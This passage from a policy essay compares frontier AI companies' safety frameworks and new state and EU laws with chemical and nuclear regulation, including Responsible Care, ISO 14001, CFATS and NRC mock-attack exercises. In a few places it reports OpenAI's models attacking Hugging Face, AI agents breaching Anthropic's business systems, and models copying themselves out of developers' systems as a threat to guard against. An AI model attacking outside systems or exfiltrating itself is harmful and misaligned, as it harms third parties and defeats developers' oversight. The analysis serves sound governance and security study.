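The new policy is stricter in other ways. Anthropic now has to publish a risk report every three to six months, and in some circumstances outside experts must review it. But its new safety roadmap contains public goals rather than hard commitments. Critics didn't accept the stricter requirements as a fair exchange. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. Anthropic had always said it would revise the policy, and in April it added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, which is much weaker than a promise to pause.

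Anthropic had made smaller changes to its policy before. In 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work. In May 2025, the month it first activated its "ASL-3" safeguards, it narrowed the security standard for that level so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic lists these changes on its own page of revisions, along with several that made the policy clearer or stricter.

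OpenAI's case is less clear-cut because its earlier and revised rules measure different things. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model with more than a "medium" risk, whereas its revised framework of April 2025 allowed it to release a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one. The earlier rule capped the risk that remained after safeguards. Under the revised one, OpenAI rates a model's capability and then assesses whether the safeguards are sufficient. A model with "High" capability and excellent safeguards might have satisfied both.

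The exception for rivals' releases loosens the framework, though OpenAI attached conditions, including that it would announce any change made under the exception and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the revision as a sharper focus on the most important risks, with stronger requirements for reducing them.

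OpenAI weakened part of its written policy in 2025. Its practice became stricter in 2026, but only after a serious failure in which its models attacked Hugging Face. It then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. The company described this as going beyond its current framework.

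Google DeepMind had promised less to begin with. The company said in its 2024 framework that if a model reached a warning threshold before the safeguards were ready, it would "put on hold" further deployment or development, or adopt additional protocols, which left it a way to continue. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains no promise to put anything on hold. For models that could help people cause severe harm, it requires safeguards against misuse before an external release but not before further development. The company can also judge its security adequate because it matches what other developers apply to similar models.

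Google DeepMind says that some safeguards do society little good unless all the relevant companies adopt them. It has tightened its own *Frontier Safety Framework* in some ways since 2024. The 2025 version added a threshold for models that can manipulate people, and the 2026 version raises the recommended security for several dangers and starts tracking some risks at a lower level of capability. But the 2026 version no longer has the 2024 threshold for a model that can acquire resources and run copies of itself.

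ARI is therefore right that all three companies retreated from a promise, although Anthropic retreated the furthest and Google DeepMind's promise was the weakest to begin with. All three frameworks now allow a company to consider its rivals' behaviour when deciding how careful to be.

### Why firms break shared promises

Economists call this problem free-riding. Suppose ten chemical companies share a bad reputation. Whenever one of them spends $3 million on safety, the public trusts the industry more, and each of the ten gains $500,000. If all ten spend the money, each gains $5 million, or $2 million after costs. But a company that spends nothing while the other nine pay gains $4.5 million. Each company is $2.5 million better off not paying, whatever the others do, so the arrangement will fail unless a company that doesn't pay expects to lose more than $2.5 million as a result.

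The problem is worse for frontier developers, because a company that pauses can also lose customers to competitors that don't. Investors may add to the pressure. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports an argument that the investors and computing suppliers behind billion-dollar training runs won't tolerate commitments that reduce their returns, even at a company that began with safety in mind.

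The chemical industry tried to deal with free-riding through Responsible Care, a code that its main US trade association developed while Congress was debating new rules on chemical accidents. Members had to identify what could cause an accident, write an emergency plan, train their employees and explain the risks to people living nearby. Coglianese and Nash point out that the planning mandate Congress then passed had much in common with this code. In AI, too, an industry code and a statute require much the same plan.

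### How Responsible Care performed

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared chemical companies inside and outside the programme, using the same public database of toxic releases that Bennear later used to study state planning laws. They compared each company's releases from 1987 to 1996 with the amount they estimated for plants of the same size and type. Members improved more slowly than non-members. The association didn't punish members that neglected the code in those years, and King and Lenox concluded that without sanctions, companies can benefit from the reputation of membership without following the code.

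King and Lenox found, however, that companies with higher emissions for their size were more likely to join. A company with a serious pollution problem has more to gain from a good reputation, and it may have older plants that are harder to improve. This selection effect can bias a comparison of members and non-members in either direction. For example, a code that attracts well-run companies will seem to work even if it does nothing.

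Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to remove this bias in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* They followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared members' plants with statistically similar plants owned by non-members. Membership raised a plant's pollution by about 16% on average. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so this increase was enough to offset nearly four years of the average decline.

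Joining a safety code is unlikely to directly make a factory pollute more. Members may have made less effort because the code protected them from criticism, or regulators and neighbours may have watched them less closely. The statistical adjustments could also have left some bias. Whatever the explanation, the two studies do not support the claim that the programme reduced pollution.

The programme may have worked better at preventing accidents, which was closer to its original purpose. In a companion paper, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that membership reduced the likelihood of an accident by roughly two-thirds. An explosion can shut a plant and kill its staff, whereas most of the harm from a toxic release falls on other people. If that explains the difference, voluntary codes work best where companies already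 have a strong reason to be careful. For frontier developers, such a code would then work better for protecting model weights than for delaying a model's release.

The association later made outside verification of a company's management system a condition of membership, as Coglianese and Nash describe. The pollution data in both studies end before that change took effect, so their results don't apply to the certified programme. Certification gives a company a reason to have the system it claims to have, but whether pollution then falls depends on the system's goals.

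### What an ISO 14001 certificate covers

ISO 14001 is an international standard for environmental management systems. A facility sets its own environmental goals, measures its progress and corrects problems, and an outside auditor can certify that it has a system for doing so. But a factory that aims to cut a pollutant by 1% could earn the same certificate as one that aims to cut it by 30%.

A large customer can make the standard almost compulsory. From 2003 Ford required its main suppliers of parts such as tires, seats and wiring to meet it. This gave suppliers a commercial reason to comply without a law, and Ford didn't have to set pollution limits for hundreds of processes. Governments could use their purchasing power in the same way when they buy AI. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal agencies refuse to use frontier systems that haven't had a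 recognised safety evaluation.

The research on ISO 14001 is mixed but more encouraging than the pollution studies of Responsible Care. Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied several thousand American facilities. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, they found that certified facilities spent less time violating air pollution law than similar uncertified facilities. In *Covenants with Weak Swords*, they found that certified facilities also reduced their emissions faster. Both papers adjusted for differences between facilities that chose to join and those that didn't. Potoski and Prakash think outside audits, which Responsible Care lacked at the time, gave the standard some force even though auditors don't publish their findings.

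Other researchers have found less benefit from management systems. In *ISO 14001 certification and environmental performance in Quebec's pulp and paper industry*, Barla (2007) found that certification didn't reduce the solid particles in paper mills' wastewater or the amount of water they discharged. Coglianese and Nash report that British facilities with management systems had no fewer accidents than others. These results don't necessarily conflict with Potoski and Prakash's, because a system that reminds managers of permits and deadlines could improve compliance with the law while doing little to reduce pollution that the law allows.

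AI developers already use a standard of the same type, ISO 42001, which covers AI management systems. OpenAI lists it among the standards that inform its plan for complying with the new laws. An auditor could certify that a developer reviews its risks every quarter and assigns someone to each of them, but that wouldn't show that a model is safe to release.

### What changes when a promise becomes law

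A law covers companies that would never join a voluntary code. Robert Kagan and his colleagues studied pulp and paper mills in four countries and sorted their managers into five types, from "true believers", who went well beyond the law, to "environmental laggards", who resisted even its basic requirements. A voluntary code will probably attract mostly true believers and managers like them, along with some who want the publicity. A law also covers the laggards, who may have the most room to improve.

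xAI didn't answer the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey and received a failing grade, and Meta declined to sign the EU code. SB 53 applies to either company, whether or not it agrees, if it has trained a model above the threshold and has enough revenue. A law can also carry fines, which the Seoul commitments couldn't, and a company can't withdraw from it as it can from a trade association.

But the US state laws let companies choose most of the content of their frameworks and change it. SB 53 had been in force for less than eight weeks when Anthropic replaced its policy. The law didn't require the company to keep its promise to pause. Even if the promise had been part of the framework required by the law, Anthropic could have removed it by publishing the new version with a justification.

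Anthropic and OpenAI have also separated their legal plans from their voluntary ones. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and addresses legal requirements that go beyond that policy in separate documents, including a Frontier Compliance Framework. OpenAI (2026) uses its Frontier Governance Framework to address the new laws and says that its Preparedness Framework includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". If courts accept the separation, the duty to follow a plan will apply most clearly to the documents the companies wrote for the regulator, and their most ambitious promises could remain voluntary.

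### Whether law sets a floor or discourages ambition

Supporters of codification argue that it guarantees the public a minimum. A developer can weaken its framework, but it can't drop it or stop reporting on its models. The law can also add things that a company had left out. For example, OpenAI's document for the new laws covers loss of control, which its Preparedness Framework doesn't treat as a separate category. The Midas Project was able to complain about missing risk tiers only because that document existed.

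Others worry that the legal minimum will mostly reflect what companies were already willing to do. ARI argues that people who might benefit from weak oversight shouldn't write the rules that bind them. The history of the state laws supports this worry somewhat, since the bills that passed were the ones closest to industry practice. But legislators may have chosen those practices because companies had shown they were feasible. The two explanations are hard to separate, because a company is unlikely to have tried a safeguard that it considered too expensive.

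The minimum requirements in state laws can become the maximum if a federal law copies them and bars states from going further. OpenAI's proposal would build a national law on the state ones, adding a yearly outside audit and a government evaluation of the most capable models before release. The government could recommend safeguards but not block a release, and states could no longer regulate the same risks. OpenAI calls the state requirements a foundation and "not its endpoint", but if Congress adopted them and then failed to update them, no state could raise the standard.

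Binding a company to its promises may also make it promise less. In the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, someone who worked on Anthropic's original policy writes that they would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first version if they had thought about revisions as strictly as some critics do. They would rather people judged each change on its merits. Strict treatment could also discourage disclosures like Anthropic's in 2024 that its tests were three days late. Under SB 53, a similar admission might be evidence of a violation.

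A reply to the same post on another forum objects that Anthropic could have made its commitments conditional on its rivals from the start, and calls the later change "massive". This complaint about honesty is reasonable, because people who rely on a company's promise ought to know if the company intends to keep it only while its rivals keep theirs. A law requiring companies to state such conditions in advance would make their frameworks less impressive but more accurate.

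Some benefit would still be lost if companies stopped making ambitious promises. Anthropic says it developed better filters for dangerous biological content because it needed them to meet the standard in its original policy, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. Anthropic did publish first, but that doesn't show that it influenced the others, and its account of its own motives is hard to check. If that account is even partly right, though, an ambitious promise did some good before the company abandoned part of it.

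Legislators could reduce this drawback by treating minimum requirements and ambitions differently. The law would set the minimum and penalise companies that missed it. A company could also publish more ambitious goals, as Anthropic does in its roadmap, and would not be fined for missing them as long as it reported its progress truthfully. The current state laws include penalties but don't set much of a minimum.

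A common minimum would also address the reason companies give for retreating from their commitments. Anthropic has said it will follow its recommendations for the industry if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so. A law requiring everyone to adopt those safeguards could provide some of that confidence. A state law couldn't provide all of it, because some competitors are abroad. SB 53 provides very little, because a rival can comply by following a much weaker framework.

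### What voluntary codes can tell us about binding laws

The studies of Responsible Care and ISO 14001 cover companies that chose to join and could leave. Their results therefore reflect both the effect of the code and differences between the companies that joined and those that didn't. A law that covers every large developer removes that choice, so the finding that members of Responsible Care polluted more doesn't imply that companies under SB 53 will become less careful.

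Whether a law would do better also depends on why Responsible Care failed to reduce pollution. If the reason was that nobody punished companies that ignored it, a law with adequate penalties could succeed. If the reason was that companies chose easy goals, a law that lets them choose their own goals would have the same weakness, however large the fines. King and Lenox favour the first explanation, but their comparison can't rule out the second, because the programme had neither sanctions nor a required result.

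Bennear's study of mandatory planning laws provides a rough check, since it used the same database over some of the same years. Those laws also mostly let factories set their own goals, and she still found an extra cut in releases, which suggests that mandates can help even when firms choose the goals. But her sample covered many industries besides chemicals, and factories sometimes saved money by using fewer chemicals. A frontier developer deciding whether to pause can expect no comparable saving.

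## Security plans at chemical and nuclear sites as precedents for protecting AI models

Developers have some reason to guard their model weights, but they would bear only part of the harm from a theft, so there is a case for legally requiring them to protect the weights. The United States has required chemical and nuclear sites to write security plans, and auditors and regulators have published a good deal about how those plans worked.

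### How security differs from safety

A security plan has to stop thieves who might study it for gaps, unlike a meat plant's hazard plan, which guards against bacteria. A safety plan that covers 95% of the ways a batch can go wrong will probably prevent most accidents, but a security plan that blocks 95% of the ways into a building may prevent very few thefts, because a competent thief will search for the other 5%.

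It is hard to tell from a lack of attacks whether a security law works. A site may have escaped attack because its defences are good, because nobody wanted to attack it, or because attackers chose an easier target. If two developers have equally dangerous models and only one improves its security, a thief can steal from the other, and the public is no safer.

Secrecy is the other difference. Publishing the details of a developer's security measures would help attackers, so SB 53 sensibly lets companies redact their frameworks to protect cybersecurity. But then outside groups such as the Midas Project can't check the security part of the framework, and nobody else outside the company can either unless an official or an auditor reads the full version.

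### How the chemical security programme worked

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ran the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) programme from 2007 to 2023. It aimed to prevent terrorism, whereas the OSHA and EPA rules for chemical plants deal with accidents. A terrorist might release a toxic gas on site, steal ingredients for a bomb, or sabotage a chemical that becomes dangerous when mixed with a common substance such as water. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, described the programme's process in *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2020).

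DHS first screened facilities using a list of more than 300 chemicals, with a threshold amount for each. A facility that acquired more than the threshold for any of them had 60 days to fill in an online survey about the chemicals it held and how it stored them.

DHS then used the survey to estimate the facility's risk, based on the threat of an attack, the site's vulnerability and the likely consequences. Most facilities had no further duties after this step. By February 2018, DHS had assessed 29,195 facilities with its latest method and classed 3,500 of them (about 12%) as high-risk, according to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018). DHS put these into four tiers, with Tier 1 the highest-risk.

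A high-risk facility had 120 days to submit a vulnerability assessment and a site security plan. DHS judged the plan against 18 "performance standards" covering matters such as fences, access to restricted areas, background checks and computer security. The standards were loose. For example, the one on computer security required facilities to "deter cyber sabotage" and keep intruders out of their control systems, but set no numerical target. Each facility chose its own measures, and officials decided whether they were good enough.

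Before DHS approved a plan, analysts at headquarters reviewed it, and then inspectors visited to check that it described the site accurately and suited its risks. Inspectors generally returned within 12 to 18 months to see whether the facility was following the plan, and DHS could fine a facility that failed to fix the problems they found.

CFATS required a facility to write an adequate security plan, get government approval for it and follow it. No AI law imposes all of these requirements.

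In 2014 Congress let facilities in the two lower tiers take a faster route by adopting a list of specific measures that DHS had written. By June 2018 only 18 of the 3,152 eligible facilities had done so. Most had already submitted an ordinary plan before the option existed, but DHS officials also thought some found the list too rigid. Others may have wanted the initial inspection, which the faster route left out, because they could learn useful things about their own security from it.

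### What auditors found

DHS was very slow to approve plans. Representative Charles Dent told a hearing that DHS had received more than 4,000 by the end of 2011 and approved none (The Washington Times, 2012). *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, a GAO testimony to Congress (Anderson, 2019), reports that about 3,120 plans were waiting in April 2013, and that GAO estimated DHS would need another seven to nine years to finish reviewing them. DHS then simplified its reviews and updated its guidance. In December 2016, nine years after the programme began, it reported that the backlog was gone (Anderson, 2019).

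A similar backlog is unlikely in AI, because the laws cover so few companies. Even at the rate GAO estimated in 2013, DHS would have reviewed eight plans in about a week, though a frontier developer's security is more complicated than a typical chemical warehouse's.

The information behind the risk tiers was also poor. DHS had relied on facilities to calculate how far a toxic cloud could spread from their sites, and GAO estimated that more than 2,700 of them had got the distance wrong. DHS now had to do the modelling itself. It also compared its records with other agencies' and found about 1,000 facilities that should have reported to the programme but hadn't.

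Approval didn't ensure that facilities followed their plans. By April 2015, DHS had checked compliance at 83 of the 1,727 facilities with approved plans, and nearly half of those 83 were not fully compliant. DHS had imposed no penalties for this because officials thought it more productive to help facilities improve.

By May 2018 DHS had carried out 3,553 compliance inspections, which led to formal corrective action at only two facilities. Anderson also reports penalties totaling $38,691.88 against four facilities for failing to submit a survey or an acceptable plan. Corrective action may have been rare because facilities had become much better at following their plans. Inspectors may also have settled most problems informally, in which case we can infer little about compliance from the low number.

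It is harder to tell whether any of this made an attack less likely to succeed. A 2014 report for Senator Tom Coburn called CFATS "a broken program that is not making us measurably safer" (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2014). That report came out during the backlog, but GAO found in 2018 that DHS still didn't measure how much its inspections reduced a site's vulnerability.

DHS instead scored each facility's security plan at first submission and again at approval. Bulk Transporter's *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire* reports that, by the department's figures, security measures improved by almost 60%. But these scores can rise even if a facility's security doesn't change. For example, if a facility's first plan scored 50 because it omitted an existing alarm system, and its approved plan scored 80 because it included the alarm, DHS would record a 60% improvement.

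DHS told GAO that it was very difficult to put a number on vulnerability. In 2021 it said it also rescored a plan when an inspection led to a newly approved version, and GAO accepted this as progress. The scores then reflected some of what inspectors found, but they still didn't measure whether a site would stop an intruder.

### After the programme lapsed

CFATS ended on 28 July 2023 because Congress let its legal authority expire. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two years, but the motion to consider the bill was blocked in the Senate two days before the deadline, possibly by a senator's objection (Congressional Research Service, *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security*, 2023).

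Owners of high-risk sites now decide for themselves what security they need, according to GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that ran CFATS, offers voluntary help. But its active chemical security staff fell from 214 to 52 in a year, and it has stopped most on-site assessments.

When CFATS lapsed, about 3,200 sites lost their legal duties on the same day, so CISA could have learned a lot by going back to a sample of them to see which safeguards the owners kept. CISA told GAO that it hadn't assessed the effects, and it no longer keeps the old inspection data in a form that GAO could review. After 16 years of CFATS and three years without it, there is still no good estimate of what the programme achieved.

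Vetting staff against the government's terrorist watchlist was the service that the companies and trade associations GAO interviewed missed most. CISA had vetted about 500,000 people and found 13 on the list. The service cost about $500,000 a year. Private companies can't replace it because they have no access to the list. GAO recommended a voluntary version, but DHS disagreed, citing the legal and practical problems of running one without the old regulations.

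### Defining the attacker at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also approves security plans, but it gives nuclear plants a clearer standard to meet. It defines a "design basis threat", a description of the attackers a plant must be able to defeat, including their equipment and tactics. Power plants must be able to stop attackers from sabotaging the reactor. Two sites that handle highly enriched uranium must also be able to stop attackers from stealing it.

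Defining the attacker a plant must be able to defeat lets officials judge its security plan without prescribing details such as the height of the fence. The plant can use more guards, thicker walls or better sensors, as long as the combination defeats that attacker. Defining the attacker also limits the plant's duty, since the owner doesn't have to prepare for every imaginable enemy.

The NRC then tests the plan with a mock attack, called a force-on-force exercise. It has run these exercises since 1991, at first every eight years and then, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, every three years, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

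NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* explains how an exercise works. Inspectors first walk around the site, study its defences and try out attacks on a model of the plant. With help from serving members of US Special Operations Command, they design scenarios that target the plant's possible weak points. A mock attack force then tries to reach and "destroy" a target set, meaning a group of equipment whose loss would probably cause serious damage to the reactor core or the spent fuel pool. Electronic gear simulates the weapons, and a separate team of guards protects the plant during the exercise.

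In 2025 the NRC ran 33 exercises at 18 sites. It rated 30 effective, one marginal and two ineffective. A marginal rating means that the guards lost part of the target set but not all of it. From 2018 to 2025, the NRC rated between zero and two exercises ineffective each year.

These results are better evidence than a plan score because they come from exercises in which people tried to break in. But they probably overstate how well plants would do in a real attack, because a plant has to provide a second team of guards for the exercise and so knows it is coming. Oddly, the NRC classed the findings from every ineffective exercise since 2018 as having very low security significance. There may be good reasons for this, but outsiders can't judge because the NRC keeps the details secret to avoid helping a real attacker.

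Computer security accounted for 41 of the 61 security findings at nuclear power plants in 2025, far more than mock attacks did. The NRC expects fewer such findings as the plants' cybersecurity programmes mature.

The exercises will become less independent after the 2026–2028 cycle. In April 2026, the commissioners decided that the NRC will then observe a single exercise run by the plant instead of running its own (Safford, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) says that the wider overhaul of security inspections will roughly halve the resources they require, and that the agency will keep its authority to approve attack scenarios.

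In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), nuclear safety specialist Edwin Lyman compared the planned exercises to professional wrestling. The comparison is a campaigner's, but the plants do have a conflict of interest, because a plant that supplies its own mock attackers has little reason to hire the best ones. The NRC's commissioners told staff to adjust oversight promptly if performance declines significantly, but a decline will be harder to notice if the plants run the exercises meant to reveal it.

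### What the AI rules require

SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use cybersecurity to stop people inside or outside the company from changing or copying unreleased model weights, and then to follow that description. New York's RAISE Act covers the same topic. Neither law specifies what kind of attacker a developer must withstand, so a company that prepared only for amateur hackers could comply if it described its precautions and kept to them.

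The vetoed SB 1047 was more demanding. It would have required reasonable protections that took account of "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled and patient attackers who often work for a state.

The EU code requires companies to write a "Security Goal" that identifies the attackers their defences should stop. The goal must cover insiders, outside attackers who don't work for a state, and any others the company expects. Companies therefore have to defend against a defined threat, but they write most of the definition themselves and decide whether to expect a foreign intelligence service. The code exempts a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, since stealing it would add little danger.

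| | Who defines the attacker? | Who judges the security plan? | Who tests the defences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical sites, until July 2023 | DHS assessed the threat | DHS, before approval | DHS inspectors checked the measures in the plan |
| Nuclear plants | The NRC | The NRC, before approval | The NRC, by mock attack; the plants themselves after the 2026–2028 cycle |
| California (SB 53) | Nobody | Nobody | The law requires no test |
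| New York (RAISE Act) | Nobody | Nobody, though a state office can ask for the plan | The law requires no test |
| EU code | The company, within broad categories | The company, subject to challenge by the AI Office | The company, with outside reviewers where necessary |

Under the EU code, companies should regularly attack their own systems (red-teaming) and bring in independent reviewers where the risks warrant it. The AI Office doesn't stage attacks itself. The NRC is moving towards a similar approach, except that it will watch the exercises.

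California may not learn of a model's theft, because SB 53 treats the copying of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign agency secretly copied a model and no one was hurt, the developer would have nothing to report under that clause. The EU code treats a serious cybersecurity breach as reportable whether or not anyone has been hurt.

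### RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), from the research organisation RAND, contains the nearest thing AI has to a design basis threat. It defines five security levels, each meant to protect against a stronger attacker than the last, and describes the attackers partly by how many people and how much money they could put into a single operation.

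| Security level | Attacker it should probably stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, a few days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for an easy target | One person, a few weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal gang or an insider | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
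| SL5 | A top state agency on one of its highest priorities | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND wrote that reaching the highest security level would probably take help from national security agencies. Chemical plants also depended on the government, though on a smaller scale, because watchlist checks required information that the government held.

The levels describe attackers and suggest defences, but companies don't have to follow them. Google DeepMind has used them to set security recommendations in its own framework, with higher levels for more dangerous capabilities. A company that chooses which attackers to defend against can later choose weaker ones, as Anthropic did when it removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers its ASL-3 standard covers. Anthropic may have had good reasons, but a nuclear plant would have needed the NRC's approval to make that change.

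### Two security cases from October 2026

Cathedral, a security start-up, said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion and said that some customer details were exposed but no model weights, source code or conversations. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

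The two sides couldn't agree on what the break-in meant, partly because nobody had defined success beforehand. The NRC picks a target set before an exercise and rates the result by how much of it the attackers reach. If Anthropic's target set was the model weights, the attackers reached none of it. That doesn't prove the weights were safe, since Cathedral may not have tried to get any further, and a thief could use stolen staff messages to plan a second attempt.

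In the other case, police arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October, accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room used by executives. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, TechSpot reported that month, and the engineer has pleaded not guilty. Whatever the court decides, a firewall wouldn't stop this kind of attack, and a terrorist watchlist probably wouldn't identify the attacker beforehand. A definition of the threat that AI developers must guard against would therefore have to include employees with valid badges.

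### What AI laws could borrow

The largest gap in the state laws is that they don't define the attacker a security plan must defend against. If a regulator required developers to protect the most dangerous models against the attacker in RAND's fourth security level, officials could reject a plan that dealt only with criminals, which they have no grounds to do now.

Choosing that attacker takes good threat intelligence, which a state office is unlikely to have. Even a federal department can neglect it. Anderson notes that in 2013 DHS used no threat data for 90% of the chemical facilities it had ranked, and five-year-old data for the rest. RAND's attacker budgets may also become outdated quickly if AI agents let one person do work that used to take ten. A regulator should therefore define the attacker mainly by skills and access, and revise the definition often.

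Tiers would also work for AI, although they would rank models instead of sites. All the companies covered by SB 53 would probably count as high-risk, but a thief could do far more harm with some of their models than with others. DHS's trouble with toxic clouds suggests that officials should set the tier from the developer's raw test results rather than accept the developer's own rating.

Mock attacks are probably more practical in AI than at a nuclear plant. A developer could store a worthless file of the same size alongside its real weights, under the same protection, and a government team could try to steal it. The testers would never need to touch the real model. The developer also wouldn't need a spare team of guards, so most of its staff wouldn't have to know about the test in advance. The government team would need careful vetting, because it would learn how to steal the real weights.

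Confidential filing is the easiest element to copy, and the EU already does it. California could require developers to file their full security plans with a small group of cleared officials, and could publish only the number of passes and failures, as the NRC does. The public would learn much more from this than from a redacted framework.

But secrecy can also keep information from people who need it. When GAO asked 15 local committees that plan for chemical emergencies, 13 said they couldn't see CFATS data about nearby sites through the government's online system. Firefighters could therefore arrive at a fire without knowing what was burning. An AI regulator would have to decide early who else, such as the cloud companies that store a developer's models, needs to know about a weakness.

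### Where the comparison breaks down

A developer's model weights are harder to enclose than a chemical plant's tanks, which can be fenced. The weights may be stored on thousands of machines in several data centres, some owned by other companies, and staff need to use them every day. Access is controlled mostly by permissions, which can change in minutes. An inspector who visits every two years would learn little about what happened between visits, so a regulator would need continuous records of who had access.

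The CFATS schedule would also be too slow for AI. A facility had 60 days to complete the survey and another 120 to submit its plan, so half a year could pass before DHS began its review. In that time a developer may have released a new model and started training the next. Because weights are worth stealing even before training ends, a developer would need an approved plan in advance that set out the defences for each tier. It would then assign each model to a tier as the model's abilities became clear. The rules would also need regular updates. GAO found in 2020 that the CFATS cybersecurity guidance had not been revised in more than ten years.

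If someone steals uranium, there is less of it in the vault, and NRC inspectors check the accounts. Someone who copies a model, however, leaves the original in place, so counting the files won't reveal the theft, and the owner can't get the copy back by arresting the thief. Developers can make model weights harder to move by limiting how fast data leaves their servers. At one megabit per second, for example, copying a one-terabyte file would take about 93 days, which gives the company time to notice. But developers also need to move models between data centres quickly, and a thief could use any exception to the limit.

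An AI model may also be able to act as the intruder, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face. Companies following the EU code have to guard against models that copy themselves out of their developer's systems. Nuclear security plans don't have to cover this threat, because nuclear material can't try to get past the guards. A regulator of frontier developers would need to include the model in the defined threat, and some of the mock attacks should start from the model's position inside the developer's systems.

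## Certified planners and outside review of plans

A state with too few experts to judge a developer's plan can require the developer to hire experts to do so. Massachusetts has had a similar requirement for factories since the 1990s, and Illinois will require it of frontier developers from 2028. Whether outside reviewers report honestly on a firm depends a lot on who chooses and pays them.

"Third-party review" can mean any of four jobs.

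| Job | Question the reviewer answers | Older example | AI rules that require it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certifying the plan | Is the plan good enough? | Toxics planners in Massachusetts | None |
| Auditing compliance | Does the firm do what the plan and the law require? | Outside auditors in an EPA trial | Illinois, from 2028 |
| Testing the product | How much harm could it do? | Pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat | The EU code, with exceptions |
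| Advising | What should the firm change? | State advisers who visited Massachusetts factories | None, though auditors in Illinois can recommend improvements |

A framework might bar the release of any model that scores above 60% on a test of its ability to help with biological weapons. A certifier would judge whether the test and the limit make sense, an auditor would check whether the developer ran the test before the release, and a tester would run it again. Because the auditor checks only whether the test was run, a developer with a useless test could pass its audit every year. A reviewer can't easily do these jobs and also advise the developer, because a reviewer who suggested the test is unlikely to call it useless later.

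### Massachusetts's certified planners

A certified planner must sign every toxics use reduction plan in Massachusetts. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Toxics use reduction planners*, the section of the act that covers these planners, lets people qualify either by taking a course and passing a state exam or by having two years' experience of the work. Those who qualify by experience alone can certify plans only at their employer's facilities.

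The state's environment department, MassDEP, also requires seven years of full-time work in a relevant field, though a degree can replace up to five of them. The fields include accounting and marketing as well as engineering, which suits a job that involves judging whether a change makes financial sense. TURI, the state institute that teaches the course, lists it at 48 hours (*TUR Professionals*). It charges $2,500 to people who want to work for any client and $785 to those who will certify only their employer's plans (*Requirements to be a certified Toxics Use Reduction Planner*, 2025). Planners must renew their certification every two years and keep taking courses. Classes on treating existing pollution don't count as toxics training, because the act is meant to stop factories creating it.

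Under the Code of Massachusetts Regulations, the planner certifies "under penalty of law" that the plan meets the rules and shows a reasonable, good-faith attempt to find and evaluate ways of using fewer toxic chemicals. To do this, the planner checks, for example, whether the flow chart matches the factory and whether the costs are calculated properly. The planner doesn't promise that chemical use will fall, and doesn't have to check later whether the factory carried out the plan.

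A similar certificate could be useful in AI, where developers have a reason not to search thoroughly for dangers. A planner who had to certify the search would at least have to ask which tests the developer left out.

Massachusetts lets planners certify plans for the factory that employs them, so some planners aren't third parties. An employee who qualifies by experience needs at least a year of work related to that kind of operation, and probably understands the process better than a visitor. But the employee has a conflict of interest, because the factory pays their salary. Consultants have one too, because they can help a client write a plan and then certify it. MassDEP makes planners disclose any financial interest in the equipment a plan considers, but only to the client or employer.

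The main restraint on planners is the risk of losing their licence. MassDEP can revoke it for fraud, gross negligence or unethical conduct, and can bar the planner from reapplying for up to three years. A consultant who signs a bad plan for one client could therefore lose all their other clients too.

An AI law could license senior safety staff in the same way. Developers would not have to show secrets to outsiders, and researchers would have a personal reason to refuse to sign an inadequate plan. However, a researcher may own shares in the developer that are worth far more than a licence. An engineer at a plating works is less likely to have such a stake in their employer.

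Massachusetts has required certification since the first plans in 1994, so researchers have no uncertified plans from the state to compare with the certified ones. The planners may have contributed a lot or hardly anything to the fall in toxic chemical use.

### The EPA's trial

Around 2000, an EPA regional office worked with the Wharton business school to test whether insurers and safety consultants could serve as outside auditors, checking whether small businesses in Pennsylvania complied with the EPA's chemical accident rule. The office chose and trained the auditors, who reviewed each firm's documents, visited the site and wrote a report.

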